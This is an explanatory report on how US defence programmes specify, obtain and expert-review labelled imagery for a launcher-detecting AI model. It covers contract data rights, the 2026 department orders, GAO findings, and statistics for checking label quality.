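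The version below is harder to satisfy with useless data. Its figures are illustrative. A real office would need to justify its own figures, for example by training early models on different amounts of data.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sources | Images come from government sensors, licensed commercial satellites or staged scenes with full-size mock-ups. Each has a record of its source, sensor, date and place. Computer-generated images carry a mark and make up no more than 10% of any condition. |
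| Conditions covered | Each of the twelve conditions has at least 500 images with launchers and 10,000 without. No more than ten launcher images come from one pass over a site. In winter forest, at least 100 of the 500 launchers have the new camouflage. |
| Label error ceiling | In each condition, no more than 2% of launcher images have a wrong label, and no more than 0.1% of the other images have a launcher label. |
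| Version record | Each delivery has a version number and a list of images added, removed or relabelled, with the date, the reason and the person responsible. The record for each trained model gives the version used. |
| Delivery format | The contractor delivers original full-resolution images, labels and the labelling guide every three months and when the contract ends, in an open format that other companies' software can read. |

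The limit of ten images per pass addresses the problem of images all collected in one afternoon in the desert, because the contractor needs at least 50 separate passes to reach 500 launcher images in one condition.

The error ceiling has to apply to launchers separately because they are so rare. If analysts mislabel 300 of the 6,000 launchers as trucks, 5% of the launcher labels are wrong but only 0.15% of all the labels. That delivery would meet a contract requirement of 99% accuracy across the whole dataset. The 2% ceiling allows at most ten mislabelled launchers out of 500 in each condition, or 120 out of 6,000 overall, so the office could reject the delivery. The office also needs expert reviewers to measure the errors independently of the contractor's own count.

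The delivery terms let the programme retrain its model if it changes contractors. One of the 13 companies that GAO interviewed about their own AI purchases similarly advised that a buyer that will maintain a model itself should plan the handover of the training and evaluation data from the start.

A requirement this specific will cost more, and parts of it will go out of date. If the adversary changes its camouflage again, the contractor will still owe 100 pictures of the old camouflage. The office could keep the figures in an annex and revise them whenever users review the capability needs statement, which they should do at least once a year. The contract would have to allow these revisions and include an agreed price for swapping one condition for another. If winter images can't arrive before the one-year deadline, the office can release a first version with a written warning that nobody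 has trained or tested it for snow-covered forest.

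## Obtaining data and the right to use it

An acquisition plan can call for winter images, but the launcher programme still has to obtain them. Military organisations already hold some imagery, contractors can collect and label more, and a vendor may sell a general-purpose model already trained on other images. The source determines what the programme may do with the data and how much it can find out about them.

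### Imagery the military already holds

Drone video that an Air Force squadron records belongs to the US government, not to the squadron. In practice, whoever holds the video decides who gets a copy, and may have good reasons to refuse. The images may reveal how well a sensor works or where the drone was flying, and copying years of video takes staff time without benefiting the holder.

Classification often determines who can work with the data and on which computers. The government marks information confidential, secret or top secret according to the damage its disclosure could cause. To see it, a person must have a clearance at the right level and need the information for work. If the winter images are secret, the people who label them need secret clearances, and the engineers have to train the model on computers approved for secret data. Officials may have to treat the trained model as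 secret too, because it could reveal information about the images. If an office has worked only with commercial satellite images, adding 5,000 secret ones may require moving the whole project to another network.

Other rules protect US persons, a legal term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and many US organisations. Executive Order 12333 and the department's procedures for carrying it out allow intelligence units to collect, keep and share information about US persons only for authorised purposes. These rules don't affect most pictures of foreign launchers, but the programme might photograph mock-up launchers at a range in Nevada with a drone that also records nearby houses and number plates. An intelligence unit would then have to work out whether it could keep those frames before anyone trained a model on them.

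How these rules apply to training is unsettled. The 2024 national security memorandum on AI left the question to each agency's discretion, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Toh and Ayoub wrote it in March, before the presidential memorandum of June 2026. They also noted that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data, and that the intelligence agencies' policy on such purchases relies on discretionary standards instead of a ban.

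### What the January 2026 orders changed

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy that treats data owners' refusals to share it as an obstacle to remove. He said in a speech that month that "data hoarding is now a national security risk," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) gave the military services and other components 30 days, until 8 February, to send the CDAO their current data catalogues. A catalogue lists an organisation's data, the systems that hold them and how to get access. A May 2021 memorandum had already required catalogues, so the deadline was the new element. The strategy ordered similar treatment for intelligence data on the same schedule. It did not require the catalogues to record where data came from or how good their labels were.

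The strategy also authorises the CDAO to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, "consistent with security guidelines". A data owner that denies a CDAO request has seven days to justify the denial to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who can fix the problem or take it to the Deputy Secretary.

Suppose an Air Force command holds 3,000 images of vehicles in snowy forest and turns down the launcher programme's request for them. The seven-day rule doesn't apply, because it covers only requests from the CDAO, so the programme office first has to persuade the CDAO to request the images. If the command denies that request on 1 March, it must justify the denial by 8 March. But the strategy sets no deadline for answering a request, so the command could delay its answer.

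Once a dispute starts, the rules favour the side that wants the data. The CDAO reports to the same under secretary who hears the data owner's reasons. A companion order, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), made that under secretary the department's only chief technology officer and the chair of a new group whose tasks include clearing "bureaucratic blockers". The order added no data-access rule.

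The under secretary also sets up the strategy's monthly waiver board, called the Barrier Removal Board. The board could probably waive a department rule that requires a particular form or review before two offices share images, but it could not waive a law. Classification rests largely on an executive order, which a board inside the department has no obvious power to set aside. The protections for US persons come from the Constitution, statutes, an executive order and department procedures, and at most the procedures appear open to a waiver.

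Dalton, a critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, argued that the release power and new contract language allowing "any lawful use" together end data ownership within the department. The contract language concerns the limits that vendors place on the military's use of their AI, and it gives contractors no right to military data. But the release power alone greatly weakens data ownership, because an owner with no security objection can now argue and delay but has little ground for a final refusal.

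Advana is a repository of data from across the department. Another companion order, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), split it into a financial programme, a programme for other applications and a War Data Platform, which is meant to give AI developers standard access to data. Because Hegseth wants the department to pass a full financial audit for fiscal 2028, officials must give priority to financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data, a list that does not include launcher images. The War Data Platform was in use by June 2026, when the CDAO (2026) announced plans to move a policy search tool from the platform to another system.

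### Data rights in defence contracts

When a contractor collects or labels data, the contract determines what the government may do with them. The default terms come from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the general federal contract rules. Under the DFARS's *Technical Data and Associated Rights*, the government's default rights depend mainly on who paid. A standard DFARS clause, *Rights in Technical Data—Other Than Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), defines each level of rights. The last column of the table applies those definitions to retraining.

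| Who paid | Government's rights | What the government may do | Can another company retrain with the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone | Unlimited rights | Use and share the data for any purpose | Yes |
| Government and contractor | Government purpose rights, normally for five years, then unlimited rights | Use the data freely inside the government and share them outside for government purposes | Yes, for government work and under confidentiality terms |
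| Contractor alone | Limited rights | Use the data inside the government and share them outside only in narrow cases | No, unless the contractor gives written permission |
| Any of these, if both sides agree | Negotiated licence | Whatever the licence allows, but never less than limited rights | Depends on the licence |

The five-year period starts when the contract or amendment that required the work is signed, not when the work is delivered. If the programme signed the contract in October 2028 and received jointly funded labels in May 2030, its rights would become unlimited in October 2033.

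Limited rights would probably let government engineers retrain the model themselves, because they may use and modify the data within the government. The programme could also show the labels to support contractors hired mainly for independent advice, provided they have no ties to the original contractor or its direct competitors. These contractors could help check labels, but this exception would not let the programme hire a new company to build the next model.

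The clause fits engineering drawings better than AI. Its definitions mention neither labels nor training data. But a set of labelled images matches the definition of a computer database, which the clause keeps separate from software, so the labels most likely count as technical data. The trained model is closer to software, which the department covers under other rules. The programme could therefore have different rights in the model and in the labels used to train it.

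The government's rights to data can depend on paperwork. A contractor that wants to restrict the government's use of data has to list the data in an attachment to the contract and mark them on delivery. Under the clause, the government is presumed to have unlimited rights to unmarked data, although the contractor can ask to correct an honest mistake.

The right to use data does not include a right to receive them. The Department of Defense's *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, an older guide for buyers, warns that the rights clauses do not require delivery, so each contract must require it separately. The guide suggests that an office unsure of its needs consider a priced option, which lets it buy the data later at a price agreed in advance. Under the DFARS, contracting officers must specify the type, quantity and format of the data wherever practicable and price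 each item separately. But the department must also acquire only the data and rights it needs, and officials generally may not make companies give up rights in privately funded work as a condition of winning a contract. An office could follow all of these rules and still not receive the labels it needs for retraining if it forgot to plan for retraining.

### Owning the images but not the labels

The launcher programme gives a contractor its 200,000 images and pays a fixed price for a model that detects launchers. The contractor labels the images, trains the model and delivers it on time. The contract lists the model as a deliverable but does not mention the labels. Three years later, the programme wants a different company to retrain the model to detect launchers in snow. The programme owns the images, but the new company can't use them for this kind of training without labels.

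The programme's position depends on who paid for the labelling. If contract money paid for all of it, the government has a strong claim to unlimited rights but no copy of the labels. It has to negotiate for a copy unless the contract lets it order such data afterwards. If both sides paid, the government can pass the labels to the new company for government work once it has a copy. If the contractor used only its own money, the government normally gets limited rights at most and needs the contractor's permission to give the labels to a competitor.

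The DFARS also gives the government unlimited rights in corrections or changes to technical data it supplied, and the office could claim that labels are changes to its images. The contractor would reply that the images are unchanged and that the labels are new data in a separate file. The clause doesn't settle this, and a legal dispute could easily last through another winter.

Alternatively, the office could label everything again. At two minutes an image, 200,000 images take about 6,700 hours, or nearly 17 weeks for ten analysts who each work 40 hours a week. The office should pay the contractor no more for the old labels than that work and delay would cost. New labels also won't match the old ones perfectly, especially for vehicles under tarpaulins, so the office couldn't compare the two models cleanly. If the licence allows it, the office could use the delivered model to label the images,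 but the new model would then learn the old one's mistakes.

The office could have avoided the problem by making the labels and the labelling guide a separately priced item that the government paid for in full. It could also have hired a labelling company under a separate contract, so that the company building the model never controlled the labels. The military already buys labelling on a large scale. The Army has spent more than $100 million since 2021 on labelling by Scale AI, according to Toh and Ayoub. In 2025 Enabled Intelligence won a contract worth up to $700 million to label data for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery.

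### What GAO found in 13 purchases

Some programmes have had trouble with such terms. For its April 2026 study, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Department of Defense and three civilian agencies, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded by those agencies between September 2018 and February 2025. It chose the purchases for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common a problem is. GAO picked the four military purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

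| Defence purchase | Purpose | What GAO reported |
|---|---|---|
| Maven (NGA) | Finds possible targets in imagery for people to assess | Early contracts lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables |
| Cyclops (Army) | Improves targeting for the XM-30 combat vehicle | The Army rejected a proposal for licences at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total |
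| Project Linchpin (Army) | Provides shared AI infrastructure and testing services | Officials said buyers often budget for training a model and overlook the infrastructure it needs later |
| NIPRGPT (Air Force) | Provides a chatbot for use across the department | The Air Force used a partnership agreement outside the normal contract rules |

GAO also interviewed officials at a fifth agency, the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five agencies described difficulties, which GAO grouped into six areas: access to experts, protection of government data and intellectual property, slow contracting, requirements and contract terms, testing, and cost.

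Some officials from the more established programmes told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms. Maven's staff held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers to decide which rights they needed. Afterwards they still wanted more training on the contract clauses, but their later contracts had more specific terms on data ownership and rights.

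In a civilian case, the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a system to look for disaster damage in aerial images. It then found that it could not share the results with other federal and state agencies because it had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract.

In April 2025, the White House budget office directed agencies to put terms on government data and intellectual property into their AI contracts, but its guidance does not include what Maven learned. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined required staff to record lessons from buying AI. A new programme could therefore repeat Maven's early mistakes without knowing that Maven had already corrected them. The Department of Defense agreed with GAO's recommendation to collect lessons, including good contract clauses, and share them with other agencies.

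### Models with undisclosed training data

The contract rules give a buyer little power to obtain the training data behind a general-purpose model. For commercial products, the DFARS generally limits the department to the technical data that the company customarily provides to the public. Exceptions include data that describe changes made to the product at government expense. If the launcher programme paid a vendor to adapt a commercial image model, it could demand a description of the changes but not the pictures used to train the original model. The vendor might still agree to provide some information about those pictures.

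The programme can read what the vendor publishes, ask questions before it signs and make some documentation a condition of the purchase. It usually won't get a complete list of data sources, but it can test the model for hints that the vendor trained on some of the test images. Suppose the model finds 95 of 100 launchers in archived satellite pictures that the vendor could have bought, but only 80 of 100 in pictures taken after training ended. The model may have memorised part of the archive, or the new pictures may be harder. The vendor's records might show which explanation is right, but the programme doesn't have them.

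Vendors do not always answer questions fully. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked vendors to fill in worksheets about responsible AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit's 2022 review found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information or even basic details about how their algorithms worked. The review also found that the Defense Department lacked suitable staff and tools to assess the answers and relied on vendors to monitor themselves. The unit removed its responsible AI guidelines from its website in 2025.

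#### AI as a service

Most of the contracts and agreements that GAO reviewed in depth were for services, in which a vendor continues to provide AI capabilities and outputs. This arrangement helps because a model needs regular checks after delivery. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms.

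But a programme that buys a service may never receive a copy of the model, and the vendor may replace it with a version trained on different data. The January strategy calls for the department to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. That leaves little time to repeat the tests and even less to find out how the training data changed.

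The buyer's own data also need protection, since users may send the service sensitive images and questions. The contract should state whether the vendor may keep or train on them. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, limited vendors' access to chat data in its contracts for USAi, a platform that offers chatbots to federal agencies.

#### Agreements outside the normal rules

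The default data rights do not automatically apply to "other transaction" agreements, which generally fall outside the federal contract rules. The department can use these agreements for research, prototypes and follow-on production. They can attract companies that seldom sell to the government and worry about losing control of their intellectual property, but GAO has found that they risk less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. In July 2025 the department signed such agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each.

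Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. They also report that Hegseth has ordered the department to buy software by default through either these agreements or a fast procedure for commercial products. If the launcher programme used an other transaction agreement, it would have to negotiate for rights to the labels it had paid for, because no standard clause would grant them.

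#### What the strategy asks of vendors

The January strategy gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. By March 2026, according to Toh and Ayoub, Anthropic and the department were in a standoff over whether the company could bar the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for operating autonomous weapons.

The strategy also gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for purchases. The strategy objects to ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Dalton called the deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. An objectivity benchmark would be of little use to the launcher programme, because its model only marks vehicles in pictures.

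### Whether the department wastes its own data

The military would depend less on vendors' data if it made better use of its own. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that the Defense Department creates more than 22 terabytes of data a day, "most of which is wasted" (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024). He said much of it goes onto hard drives that people later overwrite or leave in closets. He wanted the department to send as much as possible to one central repository, where people would prepare and label it for AI.

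Wang had a commercial interest in this advice, since Scale prepared and labelled data for the government. In his opening statement, he gave no source for the 22 terabytes and no evidence that most of the data went to waste. But Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, agreed at the same hearing that well-curated military data would make the main difference in combat uses. Wang's complaint is hard to dispute for rare conditions, because if a squadron overwrites its video of snowy forest in April, the launcher programme has to wait until the next winter for more.

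The volume of data is a poor measure of waste, though. If the 22 terabytes were all 5-megabyte images, there would be 4.4 million a day. Labelling one day's images at two minutes each would take one analyst about 147,000 hours, or roughly 73 years of full-time work. Most would probably show empty roads and fields, and the launcher programme already has plenty of those images. Someone has to choose what is worth keeping, and it is sensible to delete the rest.

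A central repository also needs people to check what goes into it. The DoW Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) found that the CDAO's office had connected 78 of 387 non-financial systems to Advana without first making a data-sharing agreement, which sets out each side's responsibilities. Auditors warned that data owners without an agreement may not know that they have to record limits on how others may use their data. The office also had no checks to confirm that data arrived accurate and complete, and it did not automatically tell owners when a transfer failed.

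Officials told the auditors they had not thought the security standard applied to every system, and attributed some of the failures to staff shortages and turnover. When the audit came out in May, the department had agreed to carry out two of the twelve recommendations and had not agreed to, or fully addressed, the other ten. The audit is good evidence against assuming that data become reliable once they are in one place, though it did not cover training data for image models, so a store of launcher pictures might be more reliable.

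The January orders adopt part of Wang's plan. The War Data Platform is a shared system, but the catalogues are "federated", meaning each organisation keeps its own data and lists it for others to request. This suits the launcher programme, which only needs to find a few thousand winter images. But the strategy sets no minimum period for keeping data, so an owner could list its winter video in February and overwrite it in April.

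### Whether vendors have too much say

Toh and Ayoub argue that technology companies have gained too much influence over how the military buys, tests and oversees AI. The department relied on Scale AI, one of its vendors for large language models, to develop a framework for testing such models for military use. Industry leaders have urged the department to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software enough. Toh and Ayoub compare this with the aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing to oversee parts of its own work before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. They also note that in 2025 the Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as reserve officers to advise it on AI.

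The Army responds that these executives will have no role in its contracts with companies. There is also a practical case for involving industry, because companies build most of the leading models and officials told GAO that they lacked technical experts of their own. Wang, for one, told Congress that testing should be a standard part of buying AI.

Officials can still refuse vendors' terms, as the Army did with the XM-30 licences. Maven's staff gave several companies small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. The January strategy also limits vendors' control through its language on lawful use and by directing programme managers to require interfaces and documentation that let another company connect its own components without the original contractor's help.

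Toh and Ayoub show that people from industry hold influential positions, but they don't trace a particular purchase or test result to that influence. They argue more convincingly that the military may be unable to test or secure a system properly if a vendor owns key parts of it or restricts what the military can learn about them. They recommend that the department use its existing powers to negotiate data rights that allow real audits of commercial systems. Some vendors would charge more for those rights or decline to sell, and the DFARS limits what officials may demand for commercial products because of that concern.

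Access to a vendor's training data matters less if the government has good data of its own. A testing framework that Scale designed would be less worrying if government testers chose the images, kept them from vendors and scored the results themselves. The launcher programme could test a commercial model this way without seeing its training data, but it would need labelled images that no vendor had used for training.

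## Expert review of labels and datasets

A contracting officer can count the images in a delivery and check that the files open, but usually can't tell a rocket launcher under a net from a crane. The launcher programme therefore depends on imagery analysts to write the labelling rules and settle the hard cases. One of them may also sign off on the data. An official of the Joint AI Center, which the CDAO later replaced, told GAO in 2022 that the department can't rely on low-performing AI for warfighting because of the direct risk to human life.

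### The review, step by step

The launcher programme could organise its review like this:

1. The office chooses reviewers who know this kind of image. An analyst with years of experience in satellite pictures may be a beginner with drone video. None of the reviewers should work for the company that sells the labels.
2. The reviewers write a labelling guide. It defines a launcher, shows borderline examples and explains what to do with a vehicle that a tarpaulin half covers. It allows "unsure" as an answer, so that nobody has to guess.
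3. Analysts try out the guide on a small batch. When full labelling starts, two of them label a share of the images separately, without seeing each other's answers.
4. A senior analyst who labelled neither copy settles each disagreement, and the office keeps both original answers. If many disagreements have the same cause, the reviewers change the guide and relabel the affected images.
5. A reviewer inspects a random sample of the finished labels, plus extra images of rare or difficult kinds.
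6. The team records what the dataset contains, how people labelled it and which uses it can't support.
7. A named person signs for one version of the dataset and one use, or refuses.

Precision Federal's commercial guide to federal labelling work suggests that three to five people each label the same trial batch of 50 to 200 items. They then discuss their disagreements, revise the rules and repeat the exercise until agreement reaches a target. The launcher programme shouldn't choose this batch at random, because 200 random images would contain only about six launchers. A batch with many launchers, cranes and fuel trucks would be more informative.

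Precision Federal also recommends tagging every label with the version of the guide used to make it. If the reviewers decide in the fourth month that a launcher without its tubes still counts as a launcher, the office can find the labels that follow the old rule.

A useful signature approves one version of a dataset for a specific use. The signer might write that version 3 is fit for training a model that marks possible launchers for an analyst to check, but not if the model will be used over snow-covered forest. If engineers later add 10,000 images or connect the model to a weapon, they need a new signature.

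### What is required and what is only recommended

The department's most detailed advice on reviewing a dataset is in the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, which projects use voluntarily and can tailor. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* describes questions, templates and a list of more than 70 software tools for putting the 2020 ethical principles into practice. For each question, the Toolkit identifies who should answer and who is accountable, so a programme manager doesn't have to know every answer or work out which expert to ask.

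CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment*, the part of the Toolkit that a project works through, includes good questions about labels. They cover whether "ground truth" (the correct answer, not just a labeller's opinion) is accessible for this type of data, and whether human bias could have affected the labels. Another question is whether the data need relabelling or are "insufficient to proceed to development", which gives a reviewer a chance to refuse. But the assessment sets no maximum error rate and no minimum share of images for two people to label.

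| Step | What official guidance offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choose reviewers | Toolkit roles for each question | Recommended |
| Write labelling rules | Toolkit questions on how people labelled the data | Recommended |
| Label a share twice | Nothing specific in the Toolkit's data questions | Left to the programme |
| Settle disagreements | Nothing specific in the Toolkit's data questions | Left to the programme |
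| Inspect a sample | Toolkit question on how the project will detect errors, and optional software | Recommended |
| Record limits | A data card template, and a 2026 instruction that software teams must record significant datasets | Card recommended, list of datasets required |
| Sign | An accountable role for each action in the Toolkit | Recommended |

The binding rules are more general. Directive 3000.09 calls for auditable data sources in weapons, and a programme could comply by fully documenting its labels even if they were bad. The launcher programme's office can require the missing steps in its contract, as it did with the 2% ceiling on mislabelled launchers.

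The NGA, which took over the imagery side of Maven in 2023, has gone furthest in organising large-scale labelling. Maven has generated millions of labels, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. (GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, includes the analysis of satellite and aerial pictures.) The agency is also working on converting analysts' "structured observations", the standardised records they make in their normal work, into labels, which would save them from doing the same job twice. However, if an observation records only that a site contains a launcher, a model may not be able to determine which of five vehicles it is.

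In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) started a pilot programme to accredit AI models. Accreditation evaluates the methodology and robustness of a programme's model development and test procedures (NGA, 2024). NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the aim was to ensure that anyone who touches the agency's AI code "understands that we're staying principled" (Federal News Network, 2024). An accreditor who examines procedures could catch a programme that never inspects its labels, but could still pass a programme with excellent procedures and one bad batch of labels. The agency's planned certificate in responsible AI has a similar limit, because it covers risk and responsibility but not whether the holder can recognise a launcher.

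### How often two analysts agree

Two analysts separately label the same 1,000 images from the launcher collection, with these results:

| | Second analyst: launcher | Second analyst: no launcher |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: launcher | 20 | 10 |
| First analyst: no launcher | 10 | 960 |

The two analysts agreed on 980 images, or 98%, but most of the images were easy. Each analyst labeled 30 images "launcher". If both had assigned those 30 labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 94% of the images, nearly all of them pictures without launchers.

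Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the agreement observed and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here pₑ is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.9418, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.66.

Describing 0.66 as "substantial" agreement, as a common rule of thumb does, is too generous for this purpose. At least one analyst saw a launcher in 40 images, but the analysts agreed on only 20 of them. If only one person had labelled each image, as happens when money is short, the labels on the other 20 would have depended on who was working that day, and nobody would have known that the analysts disagreed.

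Double labelling is practical if the programme limits it to a share of the images. Labelling a tenth of the collection a second time takes about 670 hours at two minutes an image. At the same 2% rate of disagreement, a senior analyst would have 400 disputes to settle, which would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each. The disputes are also the best guide to what is wrong with the rules. If most of them involve tarpaulins, the reviewers know to rewrite the rules for tarpaulins.

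High agreement between the two analysts does not prove that their labels are right. Some of the 960 images that both labeled "no launcher" may contain launchers that they missed.

### What a sample can and cannot show

Before anyone signs off on a finished collection, a reviewer might draw 300 images at random and check their labels. If six are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%. A different sample could give a different estimate, so the reviewer can calculate a range with a standard formula, the Wilson interval. Here it puts the true rate between about 0.9% and 4.3% with 95% confidence. In a collection of 200,000 images, that is roughly 1,800 to 8,600 wrong labels.

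The analysts label trucks and cranes as well as launchers, and all six mistakes are trucks labeled "crane". None of the launcher labels in the sample is wrong, but launchers appear in only 3% of the images, so the sample contains about nine of them. If a share p of all launchers has the wrong label, the chance that nine random ones are all correct is (1 − p)⁹, which stays above 5% until p reaches 28%. By the usual 95% standard, a signer therefore can't rule out a launcher error rate 14 times the contract's ceiling.

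By the same formula, the reviewer would need to check 149 launchers and find no mistakes to bring the limit below 2%. Selecting those launchers is difficult because checking only images with the launcher label would reveal trucks that analysts mislabeled as launchers, but not launchers they mislabeled as trucks. If 300 of those mislabeled launchers were among the 194,300 images without a launcher label, a random sample of 300 images from that group would miss all of them about 63% of the time.

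Reviewers can improve their chances of finding mistakes by looking where they are likely, such as among images labeled as trucks. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists a tool, RealLabel, that uses a model's answers to flag labels that may be wrong. When a model gives a high launcher score to an object that an analyst labeled a truck, an expert can look again. But a model that learned from the analysts' mistakes may repeat them, so the flags will be more useful if the model trained on other images.

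The office can check the analysts' labels most directly by using pictures whose contents it already knows. It can mix 149 photographs of full-size mock-up launchers into the analysts' normal work without telling them which they are. If the analysts label all 149 correctly, they probably miss fewer than 2% of launchers that look like the mock-ups. Testing each of the twelve conditions separately would take 1,788 photographs and about 60 hours of labelling. That is little time compared with the original labelling, although staging and photographing the scenes would cost much more.

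### Writing down the limits

The results belong in the dataset's data card, which the Toolkit's assessment instructs projects to update after they have examined their data. CDAO's *Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* includes a template and a table of who supplies which fields. This division makes sense because the contractor knows where the images came from, the analysts know the labelling rules, and the engineers know which images they cropped or threw away.

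A card for the launcher programme might include these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and use | Version 3, for training a model that marks possible launchers for an analyst to check |
| Labelling | Guide version 5. Two analysts separately labelled 10% of the images |
| Agreement | Kappa 0.66. The analysts agreed on half of the images that either called a launcher |
| Label errors | 6 in a random sample of 300. No errors among 9 launchers, which is too few to judge |
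| Known gaps | Few winter images, and none of the new camouflage |
| Reasons to review again | New sensor, new camouflage, change in the labelling guide, or new use |
| Signer | Name, date and conditions |

The fourth entry is the most likely to be misread. If the office writes only "label accuracy 98%", the figure is correct for the sample, but a later reader will assume that it applies to launchers.

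### Too few experts

Labelling takes time from analysts' regular work. The NGA expects the amount of imagery and related data could triple over five to ten years, so the people best able to label it will also have more to analyse. Officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency told GAO in 2022 that labelling everything the department had already gathered would be too difficult. They wanted programmes to collect and store new data in a standard format that AI can use.

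More money can pay for more labellers, but it's hard to quickly hire people with ten years of experience in looking at missile units. The launcher programme could have less experienced staff remove the 180,000 images that show no vehicles, and save its experts for the other 20,000. One pass by experts would then take about 670 hours instead of 6,700. A beginner might mistake a well-camouflaged launcher for an empty field and discard the image before an expert sees it, so experts should also inspect a sample of the discarded images.

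The programme also needs people who understand data, because an imagery analyst may not notice that a sample of nine is too small. Agencies in GAO's 2026 procurement study had trouble getting such experts. k4i's *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong*, an unofficial summary of that study, lists data scientists, software engineers, and cybersecurity and privacy specialists. A data scientist, though, may not notice that an object labelled as a launcher is a crane. Few people can check both sample sizes and labels, and the department has also cut the staff of its independent test office.

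### Mistakes that two reviewers share

Double labelling works best when analysts make different mistakes. Analysts who took the same course and use the same recognition handbook may all mistake a good decoy for a launcher. They will agree with one another, so kappa will be high, and the senior analyst will agree with them too. Only evidence from outside the group, such as a picture from another sensor or a later intelligence report, can expose the error.

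To save time, the programme might have an existing model propose labels for analysts to accept or correct, but this can also create shared mistakes. People tend to accept a computer's suggestions even when they have reason to doubt them, a habit known as automation bias. If two analysts accept the same wrong suggestion, their measured agreement rises even though the label is wrong. The Toolkit includes a question about whether projects have addressed this bias among designers and users through training or system design.

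The programme can measure how wrong suggestions affect its own analysts. One group could label 200 images with known contents, each shown with a deliberately wrong suggestion, while a similar group labels the same images without suggestions. If the first group mislabels 30 images and the second mislabels 10, the wrong suggestions have added ten percentage points to the error rate. The office could then decide whether the time saved justifies the extra errors, or show suggestions only after an analyst has answered.

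### Labels for things that nobody can see

The label "launcher" describes an object in a picture, but "working launcher" or "launcher about to fire" describes something the picture may not show. Analysts asked for those labels will look for visible substitutes, such as fresh tracks or a crew nearby, and the model will learn the substitutes. The analysts may agree almost perfectly because they all use the same ones.

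The Toolkit asks projects to look for "latent constructs", its term for things that are hard to measure directly. For the launcher programme, it is usually best to label what is visible, such as "launcher with tubes raised", and leave conclusions about intent to an analyst with other intelligence. This is much harder when a system's purpose is to estimate something hidden, such as whether a person belongs to an armed group.

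### Pressure to approve

Even a careful analyst will feel pressure to approve a dataset. Refusing to sign may make the programme miss its one-year deadline, and everyone will immediately know why. If the analyst approves a bad dataset, the trouble may appear years later, in a model that could have failed for many other reasons.

The office can reduce the pressure by setting the limits before labelling begins. An analyst who can point to a 2% limit and a failed check is in a stronger position than one who says the labels seem poor. It also helps if the signer's boss doesn't run the programme, and if the signer can approve part of a dataset. In the launcher programme, the signer might approve the summer images on time and hold back the winter ones.

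### Images that the reviewers never see

An analyst can't tell from checking 300 of the collection's labels that it contains no pictures of launchers in barns. The Toolkit asks whether the project may have undersampled some classes and whether the data represent the conditions of use, but only people who know those conditions can answer.

Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes (2024), at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, offer questions for drawing this knowledge from experts early, while data scientists are still deciding how to prepare and divide the data. They want the system to perform well where people will use it, not just on the available data.

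Before showing its analysts 6,000 pictures of launchers, the launcher programme could ask them where they would hide a launcher in February and what would give it away. Analysts who see the pictures first are likely to talk about those pictures. If the answers include barns, road tunnels and snow-covered nets, the office can search the collection for each one and list in the data card any that are missing.

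### Lavender and its sample check

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, gives an unusually detailed account of how the Israeli military approved an AI system for use, but almost everything in it is disputed. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who described using AI to find targets in Gaza. The article does not name them, so outsiders can't easily check what they said. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian.

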